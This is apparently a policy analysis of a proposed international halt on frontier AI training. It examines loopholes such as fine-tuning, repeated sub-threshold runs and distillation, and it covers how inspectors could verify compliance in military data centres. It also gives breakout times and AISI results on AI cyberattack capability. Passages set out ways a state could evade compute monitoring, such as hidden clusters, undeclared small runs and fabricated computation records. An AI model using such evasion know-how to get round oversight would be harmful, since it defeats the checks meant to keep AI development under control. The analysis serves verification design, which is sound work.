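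Barnett notes that a developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. Even partial automation of AI research therefore matters for a halt, because a state could search for better training methods just by running an existing model, which a limit on training does not restrict. For this reason, Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it can substantially help to build a dangerous successor, or if someone could modify it to do so. Inspectors would then have to look for prohibited work or confirm that chips run only approved models. An army that kept such a model could no longer use it freely, and that freedom was what made the halt attractive to it.

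### Further training

The most obvious way to improve an existing model is to fine-tune it on an army's own data. Commercial developers have never seen classified reports, so this is how a military owner can add the most to the supplier's work.

The cap on post-training would hardly restrict how much text an army could teach a model. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter the model uses, and a token averages about three quarters of an English word. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, 10^23 FLOP would be enough to train on about 170 billion tokens, probably far more useful text than an army has.

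The gains from such techniques can be large for their cost. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed improvements made after pre-training and estimated how much more training computation would have produced the same gains. Most of the techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold one, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The paper included no new experiments, and the models it reviewed are now old. Suppliers have also already applied many of these techniques, so an army that starts from a finished commercial product can't expect the same gains again.

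Reinforcement learning uses far more computation, because the model has to generate many long attempts to learn from. Developers also use it to make reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) reports that, on three tests of science and mathematics, reasoning models did as well as ordinary models of similar size would have done with ten times the training computation.

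The cap would restrict this method. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by training an earlier model, V3, further. Scher and colleagues estimate about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3 and 4 × 10^24 for R1. The difference is ten times the cap, although both figures are rounded and the true difference could be much smaller. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, the cap of 10^23 FLOP would cover about 12 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each, including both generating the attempts and training on them. It would cover only about 125,000 attempts of a million tokens, which an agent might need for a complicated task. An army could therefore teach a model many short skills, but the cap would limit how much the model could practise long campaigns or hacking operations.

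Reinforcement learning also needs a way to score the model's attempts. A program can easily check whether code runs or a route is the shortest. A war game can score a battle plan, but the model will learn to win the game, including by exploiting ways the game differs from real war.

#### Adding up successive runs

The cap applies to each post-training run. The notes to the draft refer to the total operations used to train an AI, but Article IV has no rule for adding runs together. A ministry could ask to train the same model eleven times with 9 × 10^22 FLOP each time, for a total of nearly 10^24. Inspectors would have to approve each run, so they could refuse.

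Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval, and an undeclared cluster of sixteen H100s could do about fifty of them on one model in a year. Together they would use 5 × 10^23 FLOP, five times the cap. Memory would limit this somewhat, because sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes, just enough to hold one of the largest open models, and fully training a model takes several times more memory than running it. To train a model that large, the owner would have to use methods that change only a small part of its parameters.

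A treaty could close the gap by counting all training since the cut-off date towards a single total for each model and its descendants. Inspectors would then need to know which file each run started from, and at a secret site they might have to rely on what the owner told them.

### Teaching a smaller model

An army that wants to run a model on a drone or in a vehicle can use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model counts as new, so the draft would allow up to 10^24 FLOP to train it, with approval. Ordinary distillation mostly lets existing abilities run on less computing power. The small model learns part of what the large one can do, and a state whose large model has stopped improving eventually has nothing more to transfer.

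There are also limits on how small a capable model can be. Ruiloba Portilla finds that, relative to the size a standard rule recommends for the computation used, developers have roughly halved the size of their models every 15 months. One estimate he cites puts the smallest useful size at about 30% of the recommended size. Another study he cites found that a model below a certain size never learns rare and complex tasks, however much data it is trained on, because common tasks use up its capacity. That would matter to an army, since the situations it most needs a drone to handle may be rare.

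Distillation could also raise capabilities if the owner repeated it in a loop. The large model would work on each problem for a long time, and a program would keep its best answers. The owner would then train a successor of about the same size on those answers until it could quickly give the kind of answer that took its predecessor much longer. The successor would then work on problems for a long time to start the next round. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero in a similar way.

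Ruiloba Portilla can't tell from his data whether laboratories are doing this with language models, but he finds that the conditions for it are in place. The cost of generating good examples is falling fast. He calculates that the price of reaching a given score on a widely used index of model performance falls by a median factor of 73 a year. This estimate varies widely with the method. When he gave more weight to the better-fitting trends, the factor was 32,000, and when he also removed one outlying group, it was 27.

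The draft would count the computation used to train each successor. As with simulated battles, it is less clear whether it would count the computation used to produce the training examples. Scher and colleagues include "iterative self-play" in their definition of a training run, but a ministry could say that it had only asked an existing model many questions and later trained on the answers. If inspectors accepted that, the ministry could do the largest part of the work as permitted inference.

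### More computation per answer

A model's owner can improve its performance without changing its parameters by letting it reason for longer. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that a rapid shift towards using more compute for inference could undermine rules based on training-compute thresholds, because enough inference might make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP perform like one trained with 10^27.

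The data so far suggest a smaller effect. In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that developers could cut training compute about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times more compute for inference. Ruiloba Portilla gets a similar result from newer models, with about 25 times more inference needed for the same saving. In his example, on a test of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed about 14 times as many tokens (1.6 million versus 111,300) to reach the same score as models trained with 10^25 FLOP.

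Using more inference in place of training also stops working after a while. On every test, and for models from every period he studied, scores levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens. Models with more training scored higher with the same number of tokens. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, took nine times as much training computation as the smaller gpt-oss-20b and scored higher at every setting. It also gained about five times as much from each additional token on a test of scientific programming, though the smaller model gained more on a test of customer-service agents. Additional inference seems least able to replace training on long, hard tasks, which most worry the halt's supporters.

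These results are reassuring for the draft. They come from a project that Barnett mentored, though Ruiloba Portilla alone wrote it. They could soon be out of date, because on most of the tests the number of tokens a model can benefit from using has been growing. An army might therefore get more from additional inference with the models of 2027 than with those of 2025. For now, additional inference is better suited to a few difficult questions, such as how to break into one well-defended network, than to decisions an officer needs in seconds.

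### Better software and more copies

Davidson and colleagues also reviewed techniques that improve a model without changing its parameters. Programmers can write better instructions for a model, give it tools such as a web browser, or build software that splits a task into steps, checks each one and chooses among several attempts. Davidson and colleagues warn that these techniques would be hard to govern because so many people can use them.

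Scher and colleagues aren't fully consistent about whether to restrict improvements that leave a model's parameters unchanged. Their definition of the methods used to create frontier models leaves out techniques of this kind, such as prompting, but in their notes on research they say the ban should cover advances in the algorithms used for inference. An army's programmers could probably spend the entire halt improving the software around an old model, since much of that work is ordinary engineering. Scher and colleagues note that a new way of prompting could make an old model perform much better on some critical test, and they want the technical body to keep watching for this and adjust its rules.

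A halt would also leave armies with many chips that they could no longer use for frontier training but could use to run more copies of their existing models. One of the largest open models fits on 16 H100s. The Pentagon's planned national centres could power about 70,000 H100s, which is enough for more than 4,000 copies, and each copy could handle many requests at once.

Running more copies of a model helps most when the work divides easily and a program can recognise a correct answer. For example, thousands of copies could each check a different piece of software for flaws, and a test would show which flaws were real. Extra copies help much less with a single judgement, such as whether an enemy will attack, because they tend to make the same mistakes. AI research falls between the two. Many ideas for a better training method are easy to try on a small scale, but only larger experiments show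 whether they work on a large model.

### How the training limit drifts

Permitted training runs would also produce better models each year as methods improve. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, then after three years a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as good as one that took 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP at the start, slightly more than GPT-4 took. If training becomes six times as efficient each year, the same run would produce a model as good as one that took about 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP at the start.

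The table shows how much the result depends on the rate. The second-to-last column assumes that a ban on research halves the pace.

| Yearly improvement in methods | Worth of a 10^24 FLOP run after one year | After three years | After three years at half the pace | Time until a 10^22 FLOP run matches a 10^24 run at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 5.2 × 10^24 | 4.2 years |
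| 6 times | 6 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 2.6 years |
| 20 times | 2 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^27 | 8.9 × 10^25 | 1.5 years |
| 60 times | 6 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^29 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 1.1 years |

The last column matters most for secret work, because runs that small need no approval. Cheaper chips also make hidden training easier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the computation a dollar buys grows by about 1.3 times a year. If training methods also became three times as efficient each year, the same money would buy almost 60 times as much effective computation after three years.

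The technical body could lower the limit to compensate. To hold capability at its starting level for three years, it would have to cut the limit from 10^24 FLOP to about 3.7 × 10^22 at the threefold rate and to 4.6 × 10^21 at the sixfold rate. The second figure is below the level at which monitoring starts and about half the training compute Epoch AI estimates for the image recogniser ResNeXt-101. By then, a limit set to contain general-purpose models would also ban some of the narrow systems that armies were supposed to be allowed, unless negotiators exempted them separately.

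How much improvement is tolerable depends on what the limit is for. MIRI says its main aim is to prevent superintelligence, and it hopes the dangerous level of capability is somewhat above that of the best existing models. It admits to "taking a gamble" that 10^24 FLOP is too little to build a superintelligence with the methods known when the halt begins. Someone who wanted to freeze the military balance would need a tighter limit, since even modest progress could change what armies can do.

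### Why the estimates differ

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, who studied pre-training between 2012 and 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year, also from a 2024 study. Scher found a much higher rate in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covered models from 2023 to 2025 and included post-training. For each level of performance, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with the least training computation so far. The median of these lines was an improvement of 16 times a year, and an average weighted by his own judgement was 60. For the following year he expected about 20 times, with an 80% chance of a figure between 2 and 200.

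Scher's higher figures include gains that the older study left out, such as those from reinforcement learning. They may also include gains that don't come from better training methods. Reasoning models use more computation for every answer, so some of the computation they appear to save in training is used in answering instead. Developers may also tune newer models to the tests used to rank them.

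His figures measure how fast developers catch up with results others have already achieved. That is easier than going beyond them, partly because a follower can learn from the leader's outputs and published methods. In a halt nobody would be moving ahead, so a rate of 20 or 60 times a year would probably fall once followers had matched the best existing models. The bottom rows of the table are therefore most useful for about the first year. By the third year, the 60-fold row implies a training run far larger than any so far.

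Other estimates also vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models directly and finds improvements of 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10, but the researchers call the method quite unreliable because they had so little data. Epoch AI warns in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by close to a factor of ten. It also suspects that most of the progress may come from better data, which affects what a ban would have to cover. Scher and colleagues would control methods of selecting and generating data, but an army could still collect and clean its own.

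### How far a ban on research would slow the drift

Barnett thinks that a halt lasting more than a few months would need some limits on research, because so much research would still be possible under limits on training. His earlier study, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), catalogued 36 pre-training improvements used by the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much computation it took to develop each one. Half would still have been possible under a limit of eight H100s, or under a limit equal to the computation used to train GPT-2, a weak model from 2019.

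The improvements differ greatly in value, so this doesn't mean that half of the progress would have continued. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* credits the transformer with a gain of 10 to 50 times at large scale, while another method it discusses barely helps with training. Some methods show little benefit in small experiments, or even make results worse, and only help in large ones.

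*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the run: the transformer, and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. Researchers usually measure progress by the year, but leading developers' computing budgets also grew about fourfold each year over that time. If these methods helped because budgets grew, capping the size of runs would itself slow progress, even without a ban on research. The argument relies partly on extrapolation from smaller experiments, so it supports a guess that progress during a halt would be well below the historical rate, but not an estimate of how far below.

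A ban would be most effective against open research. Scher and colleagues want governments to start by restricting publishing and funding, since most researchers want legal jobs and would not work in secret. Few people can advance the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and that the most important group numbers in the hundreds. Inspectors from the United States and China could interview these people and track where they work. Barnett thinks a government would struggle to recruit many of the best into a secret project without anyone noticing.

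A military laboratory would be harder to deal with. Barnett expects that states unwilling to open their military data centres would be just as unwilling to open classified research programmes. The interviews would also lose much of their value if existing models could do the research, because a laboratory with a few trusted engineers and several thousand copies of a model that had been legal throughout the halt would not need to hire anyone whose disappearance a rival might notice.

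## Can the limits be checked in military data centres?

If a halt let armed forces run existing models and train narrow systems, they would still have thousands of AI chips in buildings that foreigners cannot enter. Inspectors would have to confirm that those chips were only running models or doing the small training runs the halt allowed. The armed forces would want to keep inspectors from learning which models they used, what data they held or whom they were targeting.

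The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, says that an ideal check would show one state that another is following the rules without exposing either side's most important secrets. It adds that a check that is reasonable for road traffic data may be impractical for state secrets. The group's main study, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), examines how governments could verify several kinds of agreement. It makes pessimistic assumptions about both technology and politics, according to a summary of the same title by IAPS, a think tank that contributed to the study. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could make rules on AI credible without exposing anyone's secrets.

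*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, gives the most detailed account of those tools. It splits the inspector's job into four parts: checking that the owner has described each computation truthfully, that the described computation obeys the rules, that the chips did nothing else, and that no hidden site exists. A state that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest part, so excellent checks at declared sites achieve little if it can easily hide other sites.

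Baker and colleagues consider only work that takes thousands of chips several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months could do about 10^25 FLOP, which is ten times the threshold at which Scher and colleagues' draft would ban training and a thousand times the threshold at which it would start monitoring. Baker and colleagues point out that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses, and that checking small runs would require more precise and more intrusive methods. Their proposals are therefore better suited to catching secret frontier training than a modest general-purpose model labelled as narrow.

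### Finding the chips

Inspectors first need to know where the chips are. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each government would have 120 days to list every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The list would include each cluster's location, the number and type of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Governments would update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the list until inspectors had certified their destruction.

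Governments could start such a register now. How far a rival could trust it depends on how many chips a state could hide. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 chips are hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. An H100 uses about as much power as an average American home, so a big site needs as much electricity as a town, and satellites can detect its transmission lines and waste heat. Scher and colleagues also suggest inspecting aluminium smelters, which use comparable power, to check that none has been converted into a data centre.

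Military sites are harder to judge from outside because large bases already have heavy power supplies, guarded fences and buildings with undisclosed purposes. Sales records are also incomplete. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The Pentagon plans mobile units with up to about 700 chips each, a size at which detection is uncertain.

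A register would also give a rival a list of targets, but Baker and colleagues consider the location of chips much less sensitive than what the chips are doing. They note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

### Inspectors, cameras and sensors

Scher and colleagues would start with permanent on-site inspectors and tamper-proof cameras, because they expect chip owners to get around today's remote methods. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, already collects data from more than 1,400 cameras and uses more than 23,000 seals that show whether anyone has opened a container or door. In a data centre, an inspector could count the chips, confirm that nobody had rewired them and make sure that idle ones stayed off. But nobody can tell by looking at a server whether it is training a model or running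 one.

Baker and colleagues propose two kinds of device for checking what chips are being used for. Sensors would measure the chips' power use, heat and electromagnetic emissions. Analysts would compare the readings with what the declared work should need, and would be suspicious if the work looked unusually slow or used too much electricity. Network taps would copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, which analysts could compare with the owner's account of the work. Both kinds of device could be added to existing chips, but engineers still have to develop the analysis and either design suitable devices or find existing ones.

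The owner would also fear that the devices were built to spy or sabotage, and the inspector would fear that the owner had tampered with them. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use a simple, published design that either can scan or take apart.

At a classified site, taps would copy some of the data the army most wants to protect. The analysis would have to happen in a small computing cluster that both sides guard, and little more than a pass or fail result could leave it. Even power readings, collected over several months, might show a rival that a headquarters uses its models more heavily before an operation, so the army could ask for those to stay in the cluster too.

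Measurement becomes much harder if armed forces may train narrow systems. If a site could only run existing models, any clear sign of training would be a violation. Once some training is allowed, inspectors have to estimate the size of each run, and small errors matter at a big site. Suppose the sensors at a centre with 70,000 H100s could account for 99% of the computation. The missing 1% would equal the work of 700 chips, which could complete a banned run of 10^24 FLOP in about 17 days. To rule out a run of that size being completed within a month, inspectors would have to account for about 99.5% of the computation. Baker and colleagues warn that methods based on sampling and approximation may not distinguish small violations from statistical noise.

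### Limits on the links between chips

Restricting the connections between groups of chips would reveal less than any of these measurements. On the draft's assumptions, a group of 64 chips, the size in Scher's example, would need under two days for a run of 10^22 FLOP, 18 days for 10^23 and six months for 10^24. An army with a thousand groups could train many narrow systems at once, but could not easily combine the groups to train one large model.

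An inspector would check the cables and switches without needing to see any data. Allowing the training of narrow systems causes little trouble here, because most of them would fit within a group. The draft also lets inspectors limit the chips' speed, memory bandwidth or number formats, which helps separate permitted from prohibited work.

The method could still fail if developers learned to train well across slow links. Larger models might also need more than 64 chips just to run, so inspectors would have to allow larger groups, which can complete a banned training run sooner.

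### Rerunning declared work

Another approach is to make the owner prove what the chips did. The owner keeps a record of each computation, including the code, the data and copies of the model saved along the way. The inspector reruns random segments on trusted chips and checks that the results match. Scher compares this to checking a cryptocurrency transaction, where confirming an answer takes far less work than finding it. The inspector can check inference the same way, by rerunning a sample of questions through the declared model.

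Results can differ slightly between runs even when the owner is honest, and a dishonest owner might fabricate a plausible record. Baker and colleagues describe further tests to catch such fabrications, but list them among the unsolved problems. Rerunning also can't detect work the owner never declared, so they would combine it with sensors that estimate the total amount of work.

This is the most intrusive method for an army, because the record contains its models, training data and questions. Baker and colleagues propose doing the reruns in a guarded cluster. The inspecting side would supply and secure the chips, while the inspected side would control the outer room, block radio signals and search everyone who left. An intelligence agency would still have to load its secrets onto computers its rival had built.

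Rerunning is also one of the few methods that could test whether a system is narrow, which power meters and limits on cables cannot do. A program that both sides had approved could run inside the cluster and check that a sonar model was trained only on sonar recordings and that it fails unrelated tasks.

### Checks built into the chips

The chips themselves could record their computations. Secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software, which could make it log and sign a statement of every computation. Confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed program on data that they keep hidden from each other. Nvidia, Huawei and others have built or announced versions of this, and the UK AI Security Institute has used some of them with Anthropic in a trial of confidential safety tests.

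Existing hardware security probably would not withstand a determined state. Baker and colleagues report that individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken hardware security from leading companies. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high official certification. Flaws in hardware are usually permanent, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips secure enough for this purpose would take two to five years to develop, and they are not aware of much progress since.

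Armies have another reason to distrust this method. The Pentagon would not want Chinese chips in its data centres, nor would China's armed forces want to depend on American ones, so each side would have to check its rival through security features that the rival had built. The draft also lists remote deactivation as a possible mechanism, but an army could hardly accept a switch that might turn off its planning tools in a war. Baker and colleagues describe a milder arrangement in which chips need regular permission to keep running, and a few of the owner's chips grant that permission while the inspector watches. The inspector would learn of any secret cluster that requested permission, but could not shut that cluster down.

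### Informants and intelligence agencies

Checks that rely on people need no new technology. Baker and colleagues list whistleblower schemes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work. They say the success of these methods depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A secret military project would probably employ a few vetted people who could go to prison for talking. Scher and colleagues concede that states may be unable to gather intelligence inside a rival's military facilities. They propose banning retaliation against informants and offering them asylum, but acknowledge that paying informants might look like paying citizens to betray their country.

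An engineer would recognise an enormous secret training run as a violation, but might honestly believe that a planning model was narrow and see nothing to report.

Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually become confident in these methods combined, but that the technical ones can probably be circumvented until researchers make substantial progress. The table compares the methods at a military site.

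| Method | Ready now? | At a classified site | If narrow training is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Yes, with gaps for small clusters | Reveals locations | Little change |
| Inspectors and cameras | Yes | Foreigners on a base | They can't see what chips are computing |
| Power sensors and network taps | No | Taps copy secret data, and power use may hint at operations | Small errors can hide a banned run |
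| Limits on links | Partly; the hardware is simple, but its reliability is unproven | Reveals little | Works well, since small runs fit in a group |
| Rerunning declared work | Partly | Requires the army's models and data | Could test whether a system is narrow |
| On-chip checks | Limited versions, not secure against states | Each side must trust chips the other built | Could test whether a system is narrow |
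| Informants and intelligence | Yes | Fewer people know, and they risk prison | Staff may not recognise a violation |

### Lighter checks for sensitive sites

The draft's exception for sites that matter to national security would replace some of the foreign inspectors' access with automated checks. Scher and colleagues point out that some large military and intelligence computers have nothing to do with AI, but would still require evidence that nobody was using them for dangerous AI work.

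Scher and colleagues admit that states could call this unfair. A company with 10,000 chips would have foreign inspectors in its building, while a defence ministry with seven times as many might have only sensors. Even if the same rules applied to the United States and China, they could favour whichever country has more military chips, because it would gain more from the lighter checks.

Lighter checks may cause bigger problems than unfairness. A state planning to cheat would naturally use the sites with the weakest checks, which would also be the most secret. Lighter checks would also replace inspectors, who are available now, with automated methods that researchers have not finished. The draft's fallback is to switch off any chips that inspectors cannot vouch for. The United States or China could presumably veto such an order for its own army's data centre, though the veto would at least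 alert the other side.

Surprise inspections would not fill the gap. Each state could face up to 20 a year and would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the decision to send them. Officials could watch the site in the meantime and search vehicles leaving it. These rules suit warheads or barrels of chemicals, but a model is a file that can be deleted or sent elsewhere within a day.

States would have less reason to call lighter checks unfair if the checks revealed less but were no easier to fool. Limits on the links between chips come closest to this, because an inspector can examine the wiring thoroughly without learning anything about the work the chips do.

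### The exemption for submarine reactors

Nuclear inspections already include a military exemption. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars most states from having nuclear weapons, and the IAEA inspects their nuclear material to check that none goes into bombs. But the treaty does not forbid nuclear-powered submarines, so paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model inspection agreement from the early 1970s, lets a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection for military uses other than explosives.

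The state must promise that the nuclear material will not go into weapons, and must keep the IAEA informed of the material's total quantity and composition. The state and the IAEA agree on how long or in what circumstances inspections are suspended, and inspections resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use. The IAEA does not approve the military activity or receive classified information about it.

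No state had used paragraph 14 when Australia, Britain and the United States announced in 2021 that Australia would get nuclear-powered submarines. American and British submarine reactors run on weapons-grade uranium, so Australia, which has no nuclear weapons, would hold bomb material outside normal inspection. It began talks with the IAEA on an arrangement in 2023. The three governments also made promises that paragraph 14 does not require. Australia will receive the reactors as complete welded units that never need refuelling, and it will neither enrich uranium nor reprocess spent fuel for the submarines. Removing the uranium would ruin the submarine, and Australia would have no plant for turning the uranium into a weapon.

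China objected anyway, arguing that the transfer of weapons-grade material undermines the treaty. Brazil, which is developing a nuclear submarine, has also approached the IAEA. Brazil already enriches its own uranium, so it cannot offer the same reassurance as Australia, which promises to do without enrichment.

An equivalent clause for AI would let an army withdraw a stated number of chips from monitoring if it promised not to use them for frontier training and reported when it returned them. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) reviews the IAEA's methods one at a time for lessons AI inspectors could use. Paragraph 14 would transfer badly in one respect. The IAEA can measure uranium before and after its military use, but a chip returned after a year looks the same whether it was used to answer questions or to train a forbidden model, and the army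 could keep that model.

The exemption for military chips would also serve different states from paragraph 14. The drafters of paragraph 14 had in mind states that had given up nuclear weapons and might one day want a nuclear-powered submarine. The five recognised nuclear powers do not need it, because the treaty already lets them use nuclear material for military purposes. The chip exemption would mainly benefit the United States and China, the states most able to build a frontier model in secret.

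The welded reactor is the more useful part of the precedent. It reassures other countries without requiring them to trust Australia's intentions, because misusing the fuel would be slow, difficult and obvious. The closest equivalent in a data centre would be sealed groups of chips with slow connections between them, so that an army would have to break the seals and rewire the building before it could train a large model.

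### How quickly a military cluster could break out

Breakout time is how long a state needs, after deciding to break or leave an agreement, to produce what the agreement forbade. For a training run, it is the size of the run divided by the combined speed of the chips. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use a low-precision number format and reach half their maximum speed, so each H100 does about 10^15 operations a second. A hundred thousand of them would do 10^20 a second and finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in just under three hours.

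The table applies the same assumptions to clusters of different sizes. The mobile, regional and national figures are rough estimates of what the Pentagon's planned centres could power.

| H100-equivalents | Example | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored | 7 days | 2 years | 200 years |
| 64 | One group with slow outside links | 2 days | 6 months | 50 years |
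| 700 | Mobile unit | 4 hours | 17 days | 4.6 years |
| 7,000 | Regional centre | 24 minutes | 40 hours | 5.5 months |
| 70,000 | National centre | 2.4 minutes | 4 hours | 17 days |
| 100,000 | Very large commercial site | Under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | 12 days |

The last column matters most to anyone worried about loss of control. A run of 10^26 FLOP is a hundred times the draft's limit and about five times the training compute Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. A national centre could finish such a run in less than three weeks.

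A real project would probably take longer than these times. A cluster of 70,000 chips rarely runs smoothly, and a developer usually needs months of experiments and data preparation before a large run. But a government could do much of that preparation in small permitted runs before breaking the agreement. Better training methods would also shorten the times. If methods improved threefold a year for three years, a national centre could match a present-day run of 10^26 FLOP in about 15 hours.

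The draft's procedures take longer than that. A state that receives a complaint has five days to explain itself, and after a decision to inspect it has another day to open the site, which makes six days without counting any deliberation. By then a national centre would be about a third of the way through a run of 10^26 FLOP, and it would have finished one of 10^24 on the first day. Monitoring could therefore detect a banned run at a large military site, but only limits that inspectors had installed beforehand could stop the smaller ones.

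An army can also train AI on a large cluster it keeps for inference unless something physical prevents it. Slow network links would delay training by the time needed to rewire the site, and cameras might detect the rewiring.

Small sites are less dangerous. A mobile unit with 700 chips could run about 40 copies of one of the largest open models, but would need more than four years for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Negotiators could reasonably accept lighter checks at small sites than at large centres. They would also have to limit the total number of chips across them, since a hundred such units hold as many as a national centre. The draft's rule of 14 days' notice before moving chips would help reveal a build-up, but an army at war could not follow it.

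Commanders may resist slow links even if inference works just as well with them. A cluster that can switch to training within hours lets an army respond quickly if its rival cheats, but the rival has to treat that cluster as a sign that the army might cheat first.

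## How much military value lies in existing and narrow systems?

Generals will want to know which AI systems they could keep before they admit inspectors or accept slow links between their chips. Armed forces already use general-purpose models and narrow systems widely but have published little evidence of how much either helps. The capabilities they would give up by halting training are easier to measure, at least in cyber operations, where testers have run successive models through the same attacks.

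### Systems already in use

Maven is the best-known American targeting system. The Pentagon started it in 2017 to pick out vehicles and people in drone footage. The data company Palantir has since built it into a program that gathers satellite images, radar tracks and intelligence reports on one map and suggests targets.

Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven. She reported in 2024 that about 20 people using it in exercises matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 staff from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Communications and databases also improved over those two decades, so the comparison does not show how much of the reduction in staff came from AI.

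Bloomberg reported less favorable accuracy figures the same year. The corps' analysts correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's software did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. One officer said he could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven and only 30 without it. Approving less accurate suggestions faster is a mixed benefit, and humanitarian critics fear exactly that. Both reports describe Maven in 2024, and later versions may do better.

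A halt would affect some parts of Maven more than others. The army could improve Maven's recognition of tanks in snow by collecting winter photographs and training on them, probably well within the draft's limits. But Maven had also come to use a general-purpose model. Constantin reports that Palantir stopped using Anthropic's models for Maven months before September 2026. Under a halt, the part of Maven that relies on a general-purpose model could get better instructions and software, but no new generation of models.

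In Ukraine, the most valuable narrow AI may be the software that guides a drone over the last few hundred metres to its target. Jamming often cuts the radio link on this stretch. The pilot marks the target on a screen, and the drone follows it without further commands. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, so a crew would need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Her figures are estimates, not the results of a controlled trial. Crews can also defeat jamming without AI by flying drones that unspool a fibre-optic cable.

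A halt would hardly affect software that follows a shape in a video image and runs on a small, cheap computer. An army could keep improving it with recordings from the front, and a country fighting a war collects more of those than anyone else.

Logistics tools can be valuable without any training. In 1991 American forces used a program called DART to schedule the movement of troops and cargo to the Gulf. Engineers had written its planning methods by hand, so no training threshold would apply to it. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which had paid for DART, later claimed that it repaid thirty years of the agency's spending on AI.

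The public evidence on newer logistics and intelligence tools consists mostly of officials' descriptions. Stanley said in September that the Pentagon was using AI to update its intelligence, logistics and warfighting, and was running a pilot to speed up contracting. MeriTalk's report included no figures from him on time saved or errors avoided.

He did give figures for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial general-purpose models. He said up to 2 million people a week use it, compared with perhaps 80,000 people in the whole department who used AI before. Staff may use the platform because it is convenient or because their superiors want them to, so the 25-fold rise doesn't show that they make better decisions. The weekly count also treats someone who asked for one summary the same as an analyst who works with a model all day.

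Much of this is probably office work, where a halt would do an army little harm. A model that can summarise a contract today will still be able to in five years. Its knowledge will become outdated, but staff can give it current documents.

### What newer models add in cyber operations

The military losses from a halt are easier to see in cyber operations, because a tester can check whether an attack worked. Stassis (2026) reports in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* that Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has called models such as Anthropic's Mythos "cyber weapons".

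The most useful series of results comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The models in the table generally had ten attempts each, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The figures for the Chinese models and the leading American ones come from a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

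| Model | Country and date | Average steps out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | US, February 2026 | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | US, April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | US, April 2026 | – | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | US, spring 2026 | – | 6 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | China, June 2026 | 11 | None |
| Kimi K3 | China, July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
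| Leading American models (unnamed) | US, by July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

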